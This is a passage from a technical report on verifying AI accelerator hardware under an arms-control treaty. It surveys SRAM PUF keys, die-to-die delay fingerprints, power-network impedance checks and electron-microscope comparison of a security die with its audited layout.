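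Strong PUFs also suit a treaty badly because the inspector's list of challenges and answers must stay secret, and the host sees the answers if both sides witness the enrolment. A weak PUF that supplies the private key for an ordinary signature algorithm avoids this problem, because the inspector needs only the public key, which both sides can see. It can answer as many challenges as a strong PUF, and predicting its answers would require breaking the algorithm.

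### Matching a 256-bit fingerprint

An inspector can also compare raw SRAM patterns without using a key. Suppose that the fingerprint has 256 bits and the inspector accepts a die if at most 25% of them, or 64, differ from the enrolled pattern. For an unrelated die, each bit ideally matches or differs with equal probability, like a coin toss. The inspector should then see about 128 differences, with a standard deviation of 8. The probability of 64 or fewer is

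P = 2⁻²⁵⁶ × [C(256,0) + C(256,1) + … + C(256,64)] ≤ 2^(−256(1 − H(¼)))

where C(256,k) counts the ways to choose k differing bits and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H(¼) is 0.811, which makes the bound 2^(−48.3), or just under 3 in 10¹⁵. The full sum is about a tenth of that. Among a million dies there are 500 billion pairs, and the bound allows a chance of about 0.14% that any pair would match by accident.

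Real cells are not equally likely to start as 0 or 1. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, found that 62.7% of the bits on their 16 boards started as 1. Two dies with that bias differ on average in 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 = 46.8% of their bits, which matches the measured average. The bias raises the bound on the probability of a false match to about 7 in 10¹², but using more memory easily offsets this. Synopsys uses 0.2 kilobytes, about 1,600 bits, for which the same calculation gives less than 1 in 10⁶⁹.

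These figures cover accidental matches between dies whose bits are independent. But a forger may know that certain cells tend to start with the same value on every die. *DUFT* (2026), a scheme in which two devices authenticate each other with SRAM PUFs, reports 0.41 and 0.45 bits of unpredictability per cell for two types of memory, where the ideal is 1. At 0.41, a 128-bit key needs at least 312 stable cells, and more if the helper data reveals anything.

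A raw fingerprint is also easy to replay, because anyone who has read the pattern once can program a substitute to return it, with a few random errors added for realism. A raw fingerprint can catch a mix-up at the factory, but guarding against a dishonest host requires keeping the pattern inside the die and using it only to make a key.

### Errors from temperature, ageing and packaging

The 25% limit has to leave room for changes in the genuine die. Researchers have measured several:

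| Experiment | Chips | Conditions | Bits that differed from enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeinzinger and colleagues | 28 boards, 90 nm | Enrolled and read at 25 °C | 3.9–4.2% on average |
| Zeinzinger and colleagues | The same boards | Enrolled at 25 °C, read at 10 or 50 °C | 5.3–7.7% on average, 11.4% at worst |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 boards | Two years of constant restarts at room temperature | 2.49% rising to 2.97% |
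| Masoumian and colleagues | Four memories on two boards, 14 nm | 18 weeks at 75 °C, equivalent to about half a year of use | 4–6% rising to below 13% |

Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* that the difference from the enrolment temperature matters, not the temperature itself. An accelerator that has just been running is hot, so the inspector should let it cool. The inspector also has to cut the power completely, because an ordinary reset can leave the old contents in the SRAM.

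Ageing weakens the transistors that hold each cell at its preferred value, so the cell gradually becomes less likely to start up at that value. *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that storing the opposite of the start-up pattern reverses the effect, because it ages the competing transistors instead. In a simulation covering about three years, this reduced the share of cells needing correction from 17.5% to 4.5%. Overwriting the pattern also stops software from reading it later.

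Masoumian and colleagues misleadingly compare their increase of 1 to 1.2% a month with the 0.74% that Wang and colleagues found in older chips. The first figure is in percentage points, while the second is relative to the starting error rate and amounts to only 0.02 percentage points a month. If the 14-nanometre result continued at the same rate, it would add 36 points in three years, and a genuine die would look almost like a different die. That is probably too pessimistic, since Wang and colleagues found that ageing slows after the first year. For the 65-nanometre process considered for the security die, Masoumian and colleagues cite earlier tests that stayed below 8% after several years.

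If bit errors are independent, a genuine die with a 13% error rate would fail the 256-bit test less than twice in a million attempts. At a 20% error rate, it would fail about 2% of the time. These figures warrant caution because the measurements in *DUFT* showed that error correction based on the average rate alone would have been substantially too weak.

Researchers first read all of these chips after they had been packaged, so the experiments can't show how many bits change when a factory solders a loose die to an interposer, fills the gap with epoxy and cures it. Heat speeds up ageing, and mechanical stress can alter transistors slightly. Before relying on enrolment, the parties should read a trial batch of dies before and after assembly. A stored key would avoid this problem but bring back the risk that somebody reads it from memory.

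### What a correct answer proves

A correct signature proves that something holding the private key received the challenge and replied. Each further conclusion the inspector might want to draw needs other evidence.

A correct answer doesn't show that the circuit is unaltered, because someone could add malicious gates without changing the key. It also doesn't rule out a relay to a genuine die outside the package or a copy of the key. If the host has copied the key, it could even load it into the compute die, which would then answer in place of a missing security die.

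Despite their name, physical unclonable functions are not always unclonable. Cook, Thompson and colleagues physically cloned one common type on a reconfigurable chip, so that a second chip gave the same output as the first. Bellemare describes another type, in which a high voltage permanently breaks down one transistor in each pair. An attacker could see the broken transistors with an electron microscope and reconstruct the key.

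### Keeping the key in one die

If the die generates its own private key, no factory machine needs to handle it. Both parties can then witness enrolment, write down the same public key and sign the register. This also protects the host, since the inspector can't later claim that a different key was enrolled.

However, witnesses see only what the die outputs. A foundry under the host's control could replace the PUF with a circuit that calculates each pattern from the die's serial number and a secret the host knows. The patterns would look random and differ from die to die, but the host could reproduce every key. Infrared imaging might reveal the extra logic, and opening some of the enrolled dies could reveal the altered circuit. Inspectors can therefore trust a key only if the circuit that generated it matches the audited design.

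The host can also attack the key while the die is using it. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the bits it processes, so precise measurements during many signatures can reveal the key. Bellemare recommends masking, which splits the key into random shares and calculates with each separately, so that no single measurement exposes it. Repeating the calculation and comparing the results can detect errors that an attacker causes deliberately. Both defences slow the die, which is acceptable for occasional signatures but could matter if the die signs a continuous record of the accelerator's work.

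Erasing the key for an infrared self-test creates a different problem, because nothing links the new key to the die that the inspector examined before assembly. The inspector would first have to get an answer with the old key, then keep the package in sight until the new key is in the register.

### Tying the answer to the package

Timing the reply limits how far away the answering die can be. Signals travel about 15 centimetres per nanosecond on a circuit board, so relaying the challenge to a die one metre away adds about 13 nanoseconds for the round trip. That is only about 1.3 clock cycles for a die running at 100 megahertz, so the inspector could notice the delay only if the genuine die always took exactly the same number of cycles to reply.

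Computing a signature takes far too many cycles for the response time to show how far away the die is. A better protocol would do the slow cryptography in advance and then time a rapid exchange of single bits that depend on the key. This could rule out a die in another room, but a die hidden five centimetres away on the same board would add less than a nanosecond, and a host with a copy of the key could use a faster chip to make up for the delay.

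Testing the package in isolation is more convincing. The inspector can disconnect every network and optical cable, put the package in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and run it from the inspector's own power supply, since a host could send data over the supply wires. If the package still responds, the key must be inside the enclosure.

Ideally, only the package would be in the enclosure, on a test board that the inspector brought. But accelerator packages are soldered down, and the heat needed to remove one could damage it. The alternative is to isolate the whole circuit board and examine its other chips, any of which could contain the genuine security die. Even when the package is alone, the inspector needs an X-ray scan to look for a second die that might be answering. If the key may have been copied, the compute die could also be the one answering.

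An agreement could make the test easier by requiring a few contacts that lead directly from the package's solder balls to the security die. Without them, the challenge might have to pass through the compute die or the host's software. Synopsys lists interception between chips as a risk. A component in the middle can't forge a signature, but it can relay the challenge to a die outside the package. Direct contacts would at least let the inspector trace the declared path on an X-ray image. Measuring the wires' electrical delay could tie the reply more closely to the package.

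### SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree

Companies that assemble packages from other firms' chiplets also want to detect counterfeits, but a supplier may not want to reveal its chiplets' secret signatures to the assembler or to rival suppliers. Two schemes from 2025 address this with multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) adds a circuit to each chiplet that "garbles" its signature, replacing every bit with a longer string built from random bits and labels. At the strongest setting, a 64-bit signature becomes 4,096 bits. The chiplet then hashes the result, producing a short code that changes completely if any input bit changes. A trusted chiplet made by the assembler checks this hash against data from the supplier without learning the signature. The package permanently stores the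 accepted hash and compares it with a new one each time it starts.

In this design, the chiplet's output can match the stored hash only if the chiplet repeats the same random values, which lets anyone who records the output replay it. New random values would prevent replay, but they wouldn't match the stored hash.

SAFE-SiP also relies on one trusted chiplet, and compromising it would defeat every check. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads that trust over several of the assembler's chiplets, which first check each other and then jointly check the rest. Each holds only a share of the secret information. If a chiplet fails the check, a different group checks it again over different wires to distinguish a bad chiplet from a bad connection. A new random number in each session stops an attacker from replaying old responses.

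| | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree |
|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Signatures, from the assembler, foundry and other suppliers | Signatures, with no single checking chiplet able to reconstruct one |
| Whom it trusts | One of the assembler's chiplets | A minimum number of the assembler's chiplets |
| Added circuit area | 1.15–7.92% | 0.48–2.02% |
| Added power | 2.11–34.08% | 0.13–1.83% |
| Time for a check | 96–192 clock cycles | 96 clock cycles, under a microsecond |
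| How it was tested | Simulated and synthesised for a 14 nm process | The same, plus a version for reconfigurable chips |

The researchers did not manufacture either scheme in a real package. The percentages are also hard to compare because the two papers give different sizes for the same test processors. CVA6, for example, occupies 1.27 square millimetres in the first paper and 0.35 in the second. *SAFE-SiP* mentions a clock of 1 gigahertz, but its slowest path takes 8.5 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to about 118 megahertz. At the 100 megahertz used for synthesis, 192 cycles take about 2 microseconds, which is still negligible for an inspection.

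Neither scheme detects malicious logic that leaves the signature circuit intact, as both papers acknowledge. AuthenTree also assumes that nobody can clone the signatures, but an inspector needs to establish this.

The larger problem for a treaty is that the assembler, which may be the host, controls the checking chiplets in both schemes. Splitting trust among five of the host's chiplets protects the inspector no better than trusting one. Each rival state could supply a checking chiplet instead, but inspectors would then have to confirm that all of those were in the package too. Hiding the signature from the verifier is also less useful here, because an inspector can already use an ordinary public key to check an answer without learning the secret.

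## Measuring the wiring and power network around the die

A signed reply shows that something with the right key received the challenge, but not what that device is connected to. The security die can supply some evidence of its connections by measuring its electrical surroundings and signing the result. It could time the signals that arrive from a neighbouring die, or test how the power delivery network (the shared metal and capacitors that carry supply current to every die) responds to a changing load. Both properties vary slightly between packages, so either could serve as a fingerprint of the whole assembly. But this fingerprint doesn't exist until the factory has joined the dies, so it can't show that the right die went in.

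### Timing signals between dies

In *Know Time to Die*, Deric and Holcomb (2022) built a PUF from the connections between neighbouring dies. One die sends a known pattern across the interposer, and the other measures how long the signal on each wire takes to arrive. These times differ between packages by only a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per wire.

The receiving die can measure such short times with a circuit that the leading types of die-to-die connection already include. The circuit shifts the phase of the receiving clock, which sets when in each cycle the die reads the wire. Normally, the die reads each bit near its middle. To measure a delay, it shifts the reading time in steps of 14.3 picoseconds (ps) and counts errors at each step.

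Both dies generate the same pseudorandom pattern, so the receiver can identify when the signal should change from 0 to 1. It gets a 0 if it reads the wire before the change arrives and a 1 if it reads later. Close to the arrival time, the result varies between attempts, and Deric and Holcomb define the delay as the point where half of the readings fail. In their example, five successive timing steps gave failure rates of 100, 87, 48, 12 and 0%, which puts the delay just before the third step. Interpolating between steps measures the delay much more precisely than the step size alone would allow, and repeated measurements of a wire typically differed by about half a picosecond.

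A single measurement also includes the delay of the clock's own path, which changes with temperature. Deric and Holcomb therefore paired wires that share the same clock connections at both ends. If L₁ and L₂ are the delays of the two wires and c is the clock's contribution, the difference is

D = (L₁ − c) − (L₂ − c) = L₁ − L₂

The clock's effect cancels out, as does much of the effect of temperature, because heat slows both wires. To test whether the clock's effect cancels, Deric and Holcomb moved the receiving clock's generator to the other die, which greatly changed the clock's path. The values of D before and after the move had a correlation of 0.869. They conclude that the clock's effect is negligible, but this is slightly overstated, because that correlation leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

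If the host altered the package in a way that slowed both wires equally, D would stay the same, so pairing would not reveal the change. An inspector should therefore record the individual delays as well.

### Results on rented chips

Deric and Holcomb tested the method on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user can reprogramme. Their model has three dies on a silicon interposer, with 17,280 wires across each boundary. They compared 20 of these devices, which they rented in Amazon's cloud, using 288 wires on each to form 144 pairs. The distance between two measurements is the sum of the changes in all the pairs:

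d = |D₁ − D′₁| + |D₂ − D′₂| + … + |D₁₄₄ − D′₁₄₄|

Two measurements of the same device differed by 68.3 ps on average and by 124.0 ps at most. Measurements of different devices differed by 847.7 ps on average and by at least 686.0 ps. Any threshold between 124 and 686 ps would have classified every comparison correctly.

Deric and Holcomb fitted a normal distribution to each group and estimated that a limit of 150.3 ps would wrongly accept or reject a device about twice in 10²⁴ comparisons. Inspectors shouldn't rely on that estimate, because twenty devices form only 190 different pairs, too few to show how often a rare near-match occurs. The averages and spreads in the paper also imply a higher rate of wrong rejections, about 2 in 10¹⁷. The wide gap between the two groups is better evidence than either rate.

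Most of the fingerprint seems to come from the transistors at the ends of the wires. When Deric and Holcomb timed changes from 1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the signals crossed the same wires but different transistors drove them. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.054. Sending signals across the same wires in the opposite direction gave a correlation of 0.045.

The method is therefore well suited to detecting a swapped compute die, because all the transistors would be different. It is probably less sensitive to changes in the interposer. A host that moved both original dies to a new interposer with the same layout might preserve part of the fingerprint, although nobody has tested this.

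### Probes, bypasses and the trusted die

A host might also attach a probe to an interposer wire to read or change the data on it. Deric and Holcomb didn't test a probe, but they calculated that an interposer wire has a capacitance of about 1 picofarad and that a fine probe would add 0.04 picofarads, slowing the signal by about 4%. For a typical wire in their experiment, the added delay would be roughly 27 ps, several times the normal difference between devices for one pair.

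However, a 27 ps change could go unnoticed in the total over 144 pairs. Adding it to the average self-difference of 68.3 ps gives about 95 ps, which is less than the largest difference Deric and Holcomb measured on an untouched device. They acknowledge that finding probes may require a test that looks for large changes in a few wires. An inspector could apply a separate limit to each pair.

The method also assumes that the receiving die is trustworthy. In an accelerator, the receiver would be the security die, so inspectors would first have to confirm that its circuit matches the audited design. An altered die could store the enrolled delays and report them at every visit, whatever it was connected to.

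Even a genuine security die can measure only the wires that reach it, so all the measured delays can still be correct if the compute die receives data over another route. The fingerprint is therefore evidence that the security die is still wired to the same compute die, but not that the accelerator depends on the security die. Deric and Holcomb's slides list probing, die swapping and interception among the threats that the method addresses, but not malicious circuits inside a neighbouring die.

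The compute die must also send the test pattern. Deric and Holcomb expect that other common connections between dies, such as Intel's, would need little modification because they already have adjustable delays on the receiving side. But manufacturers don't normally give users control of these circuits, so an agreement would have to require manufacturers to provide it.

### Testing the shared power network

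A security die could examine its neighbours without their cooperation through the power delivery network. When a circuit suddenly draws more current, the supply voltage dips. The size of the dip depends on the network's impedance, which is approximately

|Z(f)| ≈ |ΔV/ΔI|

where ΔI is a change in current that repeats at frequency f, and ΔV is the resulting change in voltage. Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, explain that different parts of the network dominate at different frequencies. The voltage regulator matters most at low frequencies, the capacitors on the circuit board at intermediate ones, and the package and die at high ones. A die that measures the impedance over a wide range therefore gets some indication of where a change has occurred.

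Mosavirik and colleagues measured this curve from inside an FPGA on a circuit board. Two sets of measurements on an untouched board differed by at most 1.67 milliohms. Removing eight small capacitors from a board changed the impedance by up to 5.95 milliohms. Polishing away part of the chip's package changed it by 18.49 milliohms, and holding an electromagnetic probe close to the package without touching it changed the impedance by 13.65 milliohms.

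*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) applied the idea to the dies inside one package. Its verifier occupies one die of an FPGA that has three programmable dies and high-bandwidth memory. Chains of simple logic gates draw current in pulses at a chosen frequency, which disturbs the supply voltage throughout the package. Sensors on the same die measure the response. Each sensor records how far a signal travels along a row of delay elements in a fixed time, which indicates the voltage because a lower voltage slows the signal.

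The verifier repeats the measurement at many frequencies and compares the readings with a trusted baseline. The neighbouring dies don't have to run anything or have a data connection to the verifier. This matters because a malicious circuit waiting for a trigger uses almost no power, so ordinary power monitoring can easily miss it.

Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of change:

| What changed | Location | Measurements per set |
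|---|---|---|
| The whole circuit: encryption, signal processing or a small neural network | Neighbouring die | 500 |
| The number of interposer wires in use: 129 or 133 | Between the verifier and the neighbouring die | 1,000 |
| The routing of one circuit, with its function unchanged | The farther die | 500 |
| Malicious logic added to an encryption circuit to leak its key | Neighbouring die | 500 |

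They reported distinguishing the versions in every experiment. For the last three, they used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. They treated a result above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a real change. The results for two sets of measurements of the clean encryption circuit stayed within those limits, while the results for the malicious version clearly exceeded them.

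The test is very sensitive to small changes because it averages many measurements. With 500 measurements in each set, two averages fail the test if they differ by about 0.28 standard deviations, and with 1,000 that threshold falls to 0.20. A slight drift in temperature could also make them fail if it lasted for a whole set.

These experiments are also easier than a treaty inspection. Monfared and colleagues made every change by reprogramming the FPGA, without physically altering an interposer. Using four more of the interposer's wires also activates the transistors at their ends, which may account for part of the signal. Adding malicious logic can also cause design software to rearrange the rest of the circuit. The third experiment detected a change in routing alone, so the fourth doesn't show how much of the difference came from the malicious gates.

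Each comparison involved different versions of a circuit on the same hardware, which is a more serious limitation for inspectors. Mosavirik and colleagues found that genuine boards differ slightly from each other, and they don't expect one sample's signature to match another's. An inspector who has opened one package and found it clean can't use its impedance curve to look for a few extra gates in the next package, because the normal variation between packages might be larger than the effect of the gates.

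The power network might also be hard to measure from an accelerator's security die. Mosavirik and colleagues point out that a sensor on one supply can't detect changes on a separate one. A 65-nanometre security die normally needs a higher voltage than a modern compute die, so the two would probably have separate supplies. The older process, which makes the security die easier to inspect, would probably make this measurement harder. The designers could add a few current-drawing circuits and sensors connected to the compute die's supply. Even then, a small die could disturb the power network of a 1,200-watt accelerator only slightly.

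To prevent a host from replaying an earlier response, Monfared and colleagues propose choosing a random combination of current-drawing circuits, sensors and frequencies for each test. The inspector would have to record a baseline for every combination in advance and keep the list secret. Having many combinations may add less protection than expected. A power network responds roughly in proportion to the current, so a host that had measured the effect of each circuit separately might be able to calculate their combined effect.

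### InterPUF and reconfigurable interposers

Both methods so far put the measuring circuit in a die, but *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) builds a delay PUF into a reconfigurable interposer, whose grid of switches can reroute signals after manufacture. As in an arbiter PUF, two signals race along neighbouring paths. The interposer repeats this for many pairs of paths and hashes the stable results into a 256-bit fingerprint. At enrolment, each chiplet hashes its own identity together with this fingerprint, so a later check can confirm that the chiplet is still on the same interposer.

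The design also includes a check that doesn't need an earlier measurement. Each switch has a slower and a faster setting. The controller starts with every switch on both paths at the slower setting and records which signal arrives later. It then changes switches on that signal's path to the faster setting until the signal consistently arrives first. On an unmodified interposer, the number of changes should be similar for all pairs of paths. A pair that needs many more or fewer changes could contain a hidden delay, such as an extra circuit in one path.

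This method could help an inspector because it might reveal a fault that was already present at the first visit. But it would miss a change that affected every path equally, and it relies on a controller inside the interposer. If the host made the interposer, the controller could report whatever result the inspector expected.

The evidence for InterPUF comes from simulation and from synthesis, in which software converts a design into logic gates and estimates their size, speed and power. Tashdid and colleagues have not yet built a prototype, even on an FPGA. The fingerprints of five simulated chips differed on average in 46.5% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%, and repeated readings agreed 98.2% of the time.

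One wrong bit changes the whole hash, so if that agreement rate applied independently to each of the 256 bits, fewer than 1% of attempts would reproduce the fingerprint exactly. Tashdid and colleagues repeat readings and discard unstable pairs to reduce errors, but only tests on real silicon can show whether this is enough.

In another simulation, a machine-learning model trained on 8,000 challenges and responses predicted new responses with 46.7% accuracy, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the disguised outputs are hard to predict, but an attacker who got the raw results of the races would find prediction easier.

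InterPUF also assumes that enrolment at the packaging plant is trustworthy, and its threat model excludes chiplets that are malicious by design. Under a treaty, the host may control both the plant and the chiplets. A reconfigurable interposer would also make the inspector's work harder, because its switches could provide a route around the security die.

### What to check before recording a baseline

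All of these methods except InterPUF's internal comparison work only if the first measurement is of a good package, because a wrong die that was there from the start would match that measurement every time. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a patent from the US research organisation, describes using the first signature as a baseline to confirm that nobody has since altered the chiplets or their connections.

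The inspector therefore has to establish what is in the package before recording its fingerprint. First, the die should answer a challenge with the key it enrolled before it was packaged, on a board the inspector has isolated. A CT scan should then show only the declared dies and joints. If the lid has an opening, the inspector can also photograph the security die in infrared and run its self-test. The inspector should keep the package in sight throughout, so that the host cannot swap it between the checks and the baseline measurement.

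After that, the inspector could ask the security die for a new signed measurement of the fingerprint at each visit instead of repeating a long X-ray scan. The die could also measure its wires whenever the accelerator starts and keep a signed log, which would cover the time between visits. If the host moved the genuine security die to another board and relayed challenges to it, the die would still have the right key, but its wires would no longer lead to the same compute die.

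The fingerprint ties the dies to each other but not to the machine in front of the inspector. A machine that relayed the key and fingerprint checks to a complete, genuine package in another room would pass both, so inspectors would still need to run the isolation test on at least some machines during later visits.

The parties would also have to decide who may see the baseline. Deric and Holcomb's argument against die swapping relies partly on the attacker not knowing the delays a replacement must match. A host that witnessed the enrolment would know all of these delays, just as it would know a strong PUF's list of answers. Tuning a replacement to within a few picoseconds on 144 pairs would still be very difficult, but Deric and Holcomb caution that it is hard to judge what a well-equipped adversary could do.

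### Temperature, ageing and reconfiguration

Measurements of a genuine package can change too, and the inspector has to allow for this without accepting a substitute. Deric and Holcomb heated an FPGA by 24.6 °C with thousands of power-wasting circuits, and the average delay rose by 24.6 ps, or 3.7%. Some wires slowed by only 0.65 ps per degree and others by up to 1.38 ps, so pairing them didn't fully cancel the effect. Without correction, the device's hot measurements differed from its cool ones almost as much as another device's would.

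They corrected for this by calculating how strongly each wire responds to temperature compared with the average of all the wires. The average delay then indicates the temperature, and the corrected fingerprint was only slightly less stable than at a constant temperature. For impedance measurements, Mosavirik and colleagues suggest recording separate baselines at several temperatures. Either approach lengthens enrolment, because the inspector must measure each package both cool and warm.

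Ageing is harder to correct. Deric and Holcomb found no effect, but their test lasted only about three hours. In *Pentimento* (2023), Drewes, Althoff and colleagues ran a new FPGA at 60 °C for 200 hours and measured the delays of wiring routes inside its die. Delays of 1,000 ps shifted by 1 to 2 ps, in a direction that depended on whether the route had held a 0 or a 1. The delays of paired wires that carried different data could therefore shift in opposite directions.

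If each of the 144 pairs shifted by 1 ps, the total distance could grow by up to 144 ps, enough to push a genuine package over the 150.3 ps limit. Interposer connections may age less than the routes Drewes and colleagues measured. Those routes pass through many transistors, while interposer connections have transistors mostly at their ends. Older chips also change more slowly. On Amazon's FPGAs, which had probably been in use for years, the same kind of route shifted by no more than 0.2 ps in 200 hours, which would add at most 29 ps to the total distance.

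An inspector could therefore run new packages for a few weeks before recording the baseline, and set the limit at around 400 ps, roughly halfway between the two groups in Deric and Holcomb's data. Updating the baseline at every visit would allow for more ageing, but it would also let the host make a series of small changes, each within the limit. It would be safer to compare each new measurement with both the original baseline and the previous measurement.

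Ageing can also partly reverse. When Drewes and colleagues switched each route to the opposite value, routes that had held a 1 returned to their original delay within 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 took more than 200 hours. The fingerprint can therefore depend on how the accelerator was used in the days before the visit. The inspector could reduce this effect by having the security die and compute die exchange a fixed pattern for several days before the measurement.

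Reconfiguration causes larger and more sudden changes. The *ChipletQuake* experiments show that loading a different circuit into an FPGA alters its impedance signature, even if the change is legitimate. A compute die has fixed circuits, but its software can disconnect idle parts from the power supply, which could have a similar effect. Replacing a voltage regulator or capacitor on the board would also change part of the curve. Mosavirik and colleagues suggest measuring before the system boots, when other chips are idle. An agreement could specify that starting state and require the host to report repairs, so the inspector could re-examine the package and record a new baseline.

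## Opening packages and comparing the silicon with its layout

Inspectors can compare the security die with its audited layout by opening the package and photographing the die with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface and can show details a few nanometres wide. Inspection from outside a sealed package can't confirm that every gate matches the layout, and this method comes much closer. In the best-documented test of this approach, researchers found 37 of 40 small changes among about 3.4 million logic cells. Inspectors can examine only a sample of packages this way, because the process destroys the accelerator.

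### Removing the lid and thinning the die

Before opening a package, inspectors should complete the electrical, X-ray and wiring measurements that could later serve as a reference for unopened ones.

Inspectors would first remove the package's lid. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from chips, reports that a milling machine can remove a metal lid that covers several dies. Because an accelerator's dies usually lie face down, this exposes the back of the security die. Inspectors could then saw out the piece of interposer beneath the die, or dissolve the epoxy around the die with acid. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* (2018), Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues used a few drops of fuming nitric acid to free the chip from a smart card. Sawing is probably safer for a thin die, because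 the interposer would still support it.

Next, the inspectors thin the die from the back. Reaching the transistors from the front would mean stripping off every layer of wiring above them, while from the back only silicon is in the way. Electrons can't get through much silicon, so Vashistha and colleagues recommend polishing it from its usual 700 micrometres or so to 1 or 2. The polishing machine has to keep measuring the surface and adjusting, because a bare die isn't flat and its curvature changes as it gets thinner. If the machine cuts too deep, it destroys part of the circuit.

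The beam's voltage determines how deep the image reaches. At 5 kilovolts, the image shows the active regions, the areas of silicon that form the transistors. At 10 kilovolts, it also begins to show the transistors' gates and some of the metal beyond them.

### How long the imaging takes

The microscope records one pixel at a time. For an area A, a pixel width p and a time t spent on each pixel, the imaging time is at least

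T = At/p²

Doubling the area doubles the time, and halving the pixel width quadruples it. Lecture slides by Asadi (2021), in *Trojan Scanner*, give times for a chip 1.5 millimetres square, made with a 130-nanometre process. Each image is 2,048 pixels wide, so covering the chip with smaller pixels takes more images:

| Time on each pixel | 1 image, 730 nm pixels | 225 images, 49 nm pixels | 5,625 images, 10 nm pixels |
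|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µs | 6 seconds | 23 minutes | 9.4 hours |
| 3.2 µs | 14 seconds | 52 minutes | 22 hours |
| 10 µs | 85 seconds | 5.3 hours | 5.5 days |
| 32 µs | 2.9 minutes | 11 hours | 11 days |
| 100 µs | 7.9 minutes | 30 hours | 31 days |

A security die of 20 square millimetres has about nine times the area of this chip. Imaging it at 32 microseconds per pixel would take four days with 49-nanometre pixels and more than three months with 10-nanometre pixels. Inspectors could scan faster by spending less time on each pixel, but the images would be noisier. When Vashistha and colleagues compared fast and slow scans, noise in the faster ones caused false alarms.

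### Stitching the images and comparing each cell

Software does the rest of the work, and *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest published account of it. Neighbouring images in their dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, overlap by 10%, and a stitching program uses the overlaps to place each image. For the 65-nanometre chip, it had to join 4,225 images, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023).

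The stitched picture then has to line up with the layout file. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image, so the software flips it. Small stitching errors had also made the picture slightly trapezoidal, and shifting, rotating and scaling it could not correct this. Puschner and colleagues therefore used a perspective transformation, which converts a point (x, y) in the layout to a point (x′, y′) in the picture:

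x′ = (ax + by + c)/(gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f)/(gx + hy + 1)

The analyst can calculate the eight numbers a to h from four points that are recognisable in both the layout and the picture, such as the corners of the circuit.

The software can now cut out the image of every standard cell, a small ready-made logic circuit. Designers choose these cells from a library of a few hundred types and place them many thousands of times. Each cell's vias, the short vertical connections between the transistors and the wiring above, appear as bright spots.

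Puschner and colleagues used software to look for added and replaced logic. It checked for added logic by searching for vias where the layout shows only a filler cell. It checked for replaced logic by comparing each cell with a template, an image of another cell that has the same label in the layout. If the result was unclear, it compared only the positions of the vias.

These templates came from the chip being examined, which is a weakness if the host made the chip. Inspectors should derive theirs from the published cell library instead.

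Inspectors also need to compare the silicon with the final layout. Vashistha and colleagues point out that foundries legitimately adjust designs to reduce defects, for example by rerouting wires, adding contacts or resizing a cell. Under a treaty, the foundry would have to declare these adjustments before production, and the auditors would have to confirm that the adjusted layout still matches the audited circuit.

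A public layout saves inspectors a lot of work. Vashistha and colleagues estimate that reconstructing an unknown circuit takes months and 50 to 100 samples, because analysts have to identify every gate and trace every wire. Comparing cells with a known layout takes one sample and, by their estimate, hours of processing.

### Forty planted changes

Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four chips that Moos had designed during his doctoral research, so the group had both the silicon and the layout files. A "red team" altered the files instead of the chips, which produces the same kind of mismatch, and a "blue team" had to find the differences without knowing where they were. The red team made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four replaced a logic cell with a filler cell, so that the chip appeared to contain added logic, and six replaced one logic cell with another.

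| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

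The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3,410,580 cells. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. (The university's press release gives the number of cells only as "more than 1.5 million".)

The blue team found every added cell, even though each change affected only one cell, so inspectors should easily notice an addition as large as the 1,341 malicious gates in the 2008 demonstration.

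The perfect score on the three older chips is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only 30 changes. A method that missed one change in ten would still have about a 4% chance of finding all 30. The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas a host would choose the ones hardest to see.

### What each false alarm costs

For most false alarms, a person has to compare the suspicious cell with its template by eye. If each comparison takes a minute, the 517 alarms would take about nine hours. A 20-square-millimetre security die filled with logic at the density of the 65-nanometre chip would contain about 6 million cells. At the rates in the table, inspectors would need ten days to image it and would get about 65 false alarms, which would take roughly an hour to check. The same number of cells on a 28-nanometre die would produce about 1,500 false alarms.

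Dirt is more troublesome than noise because it hides the cell. Dust or debris caused false alarms at 161 cells, and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum warn that a single speck or hair can cover a whole row on the 28-nanometre chip. Inspectors may be able to clean the die and photograph the same place again. If polishing has damaged the cell, they can't recover it. They could look at the same place on another die, but that wouldn't show that the damaged die was unaltered, since the host might have altered only some of the dies.

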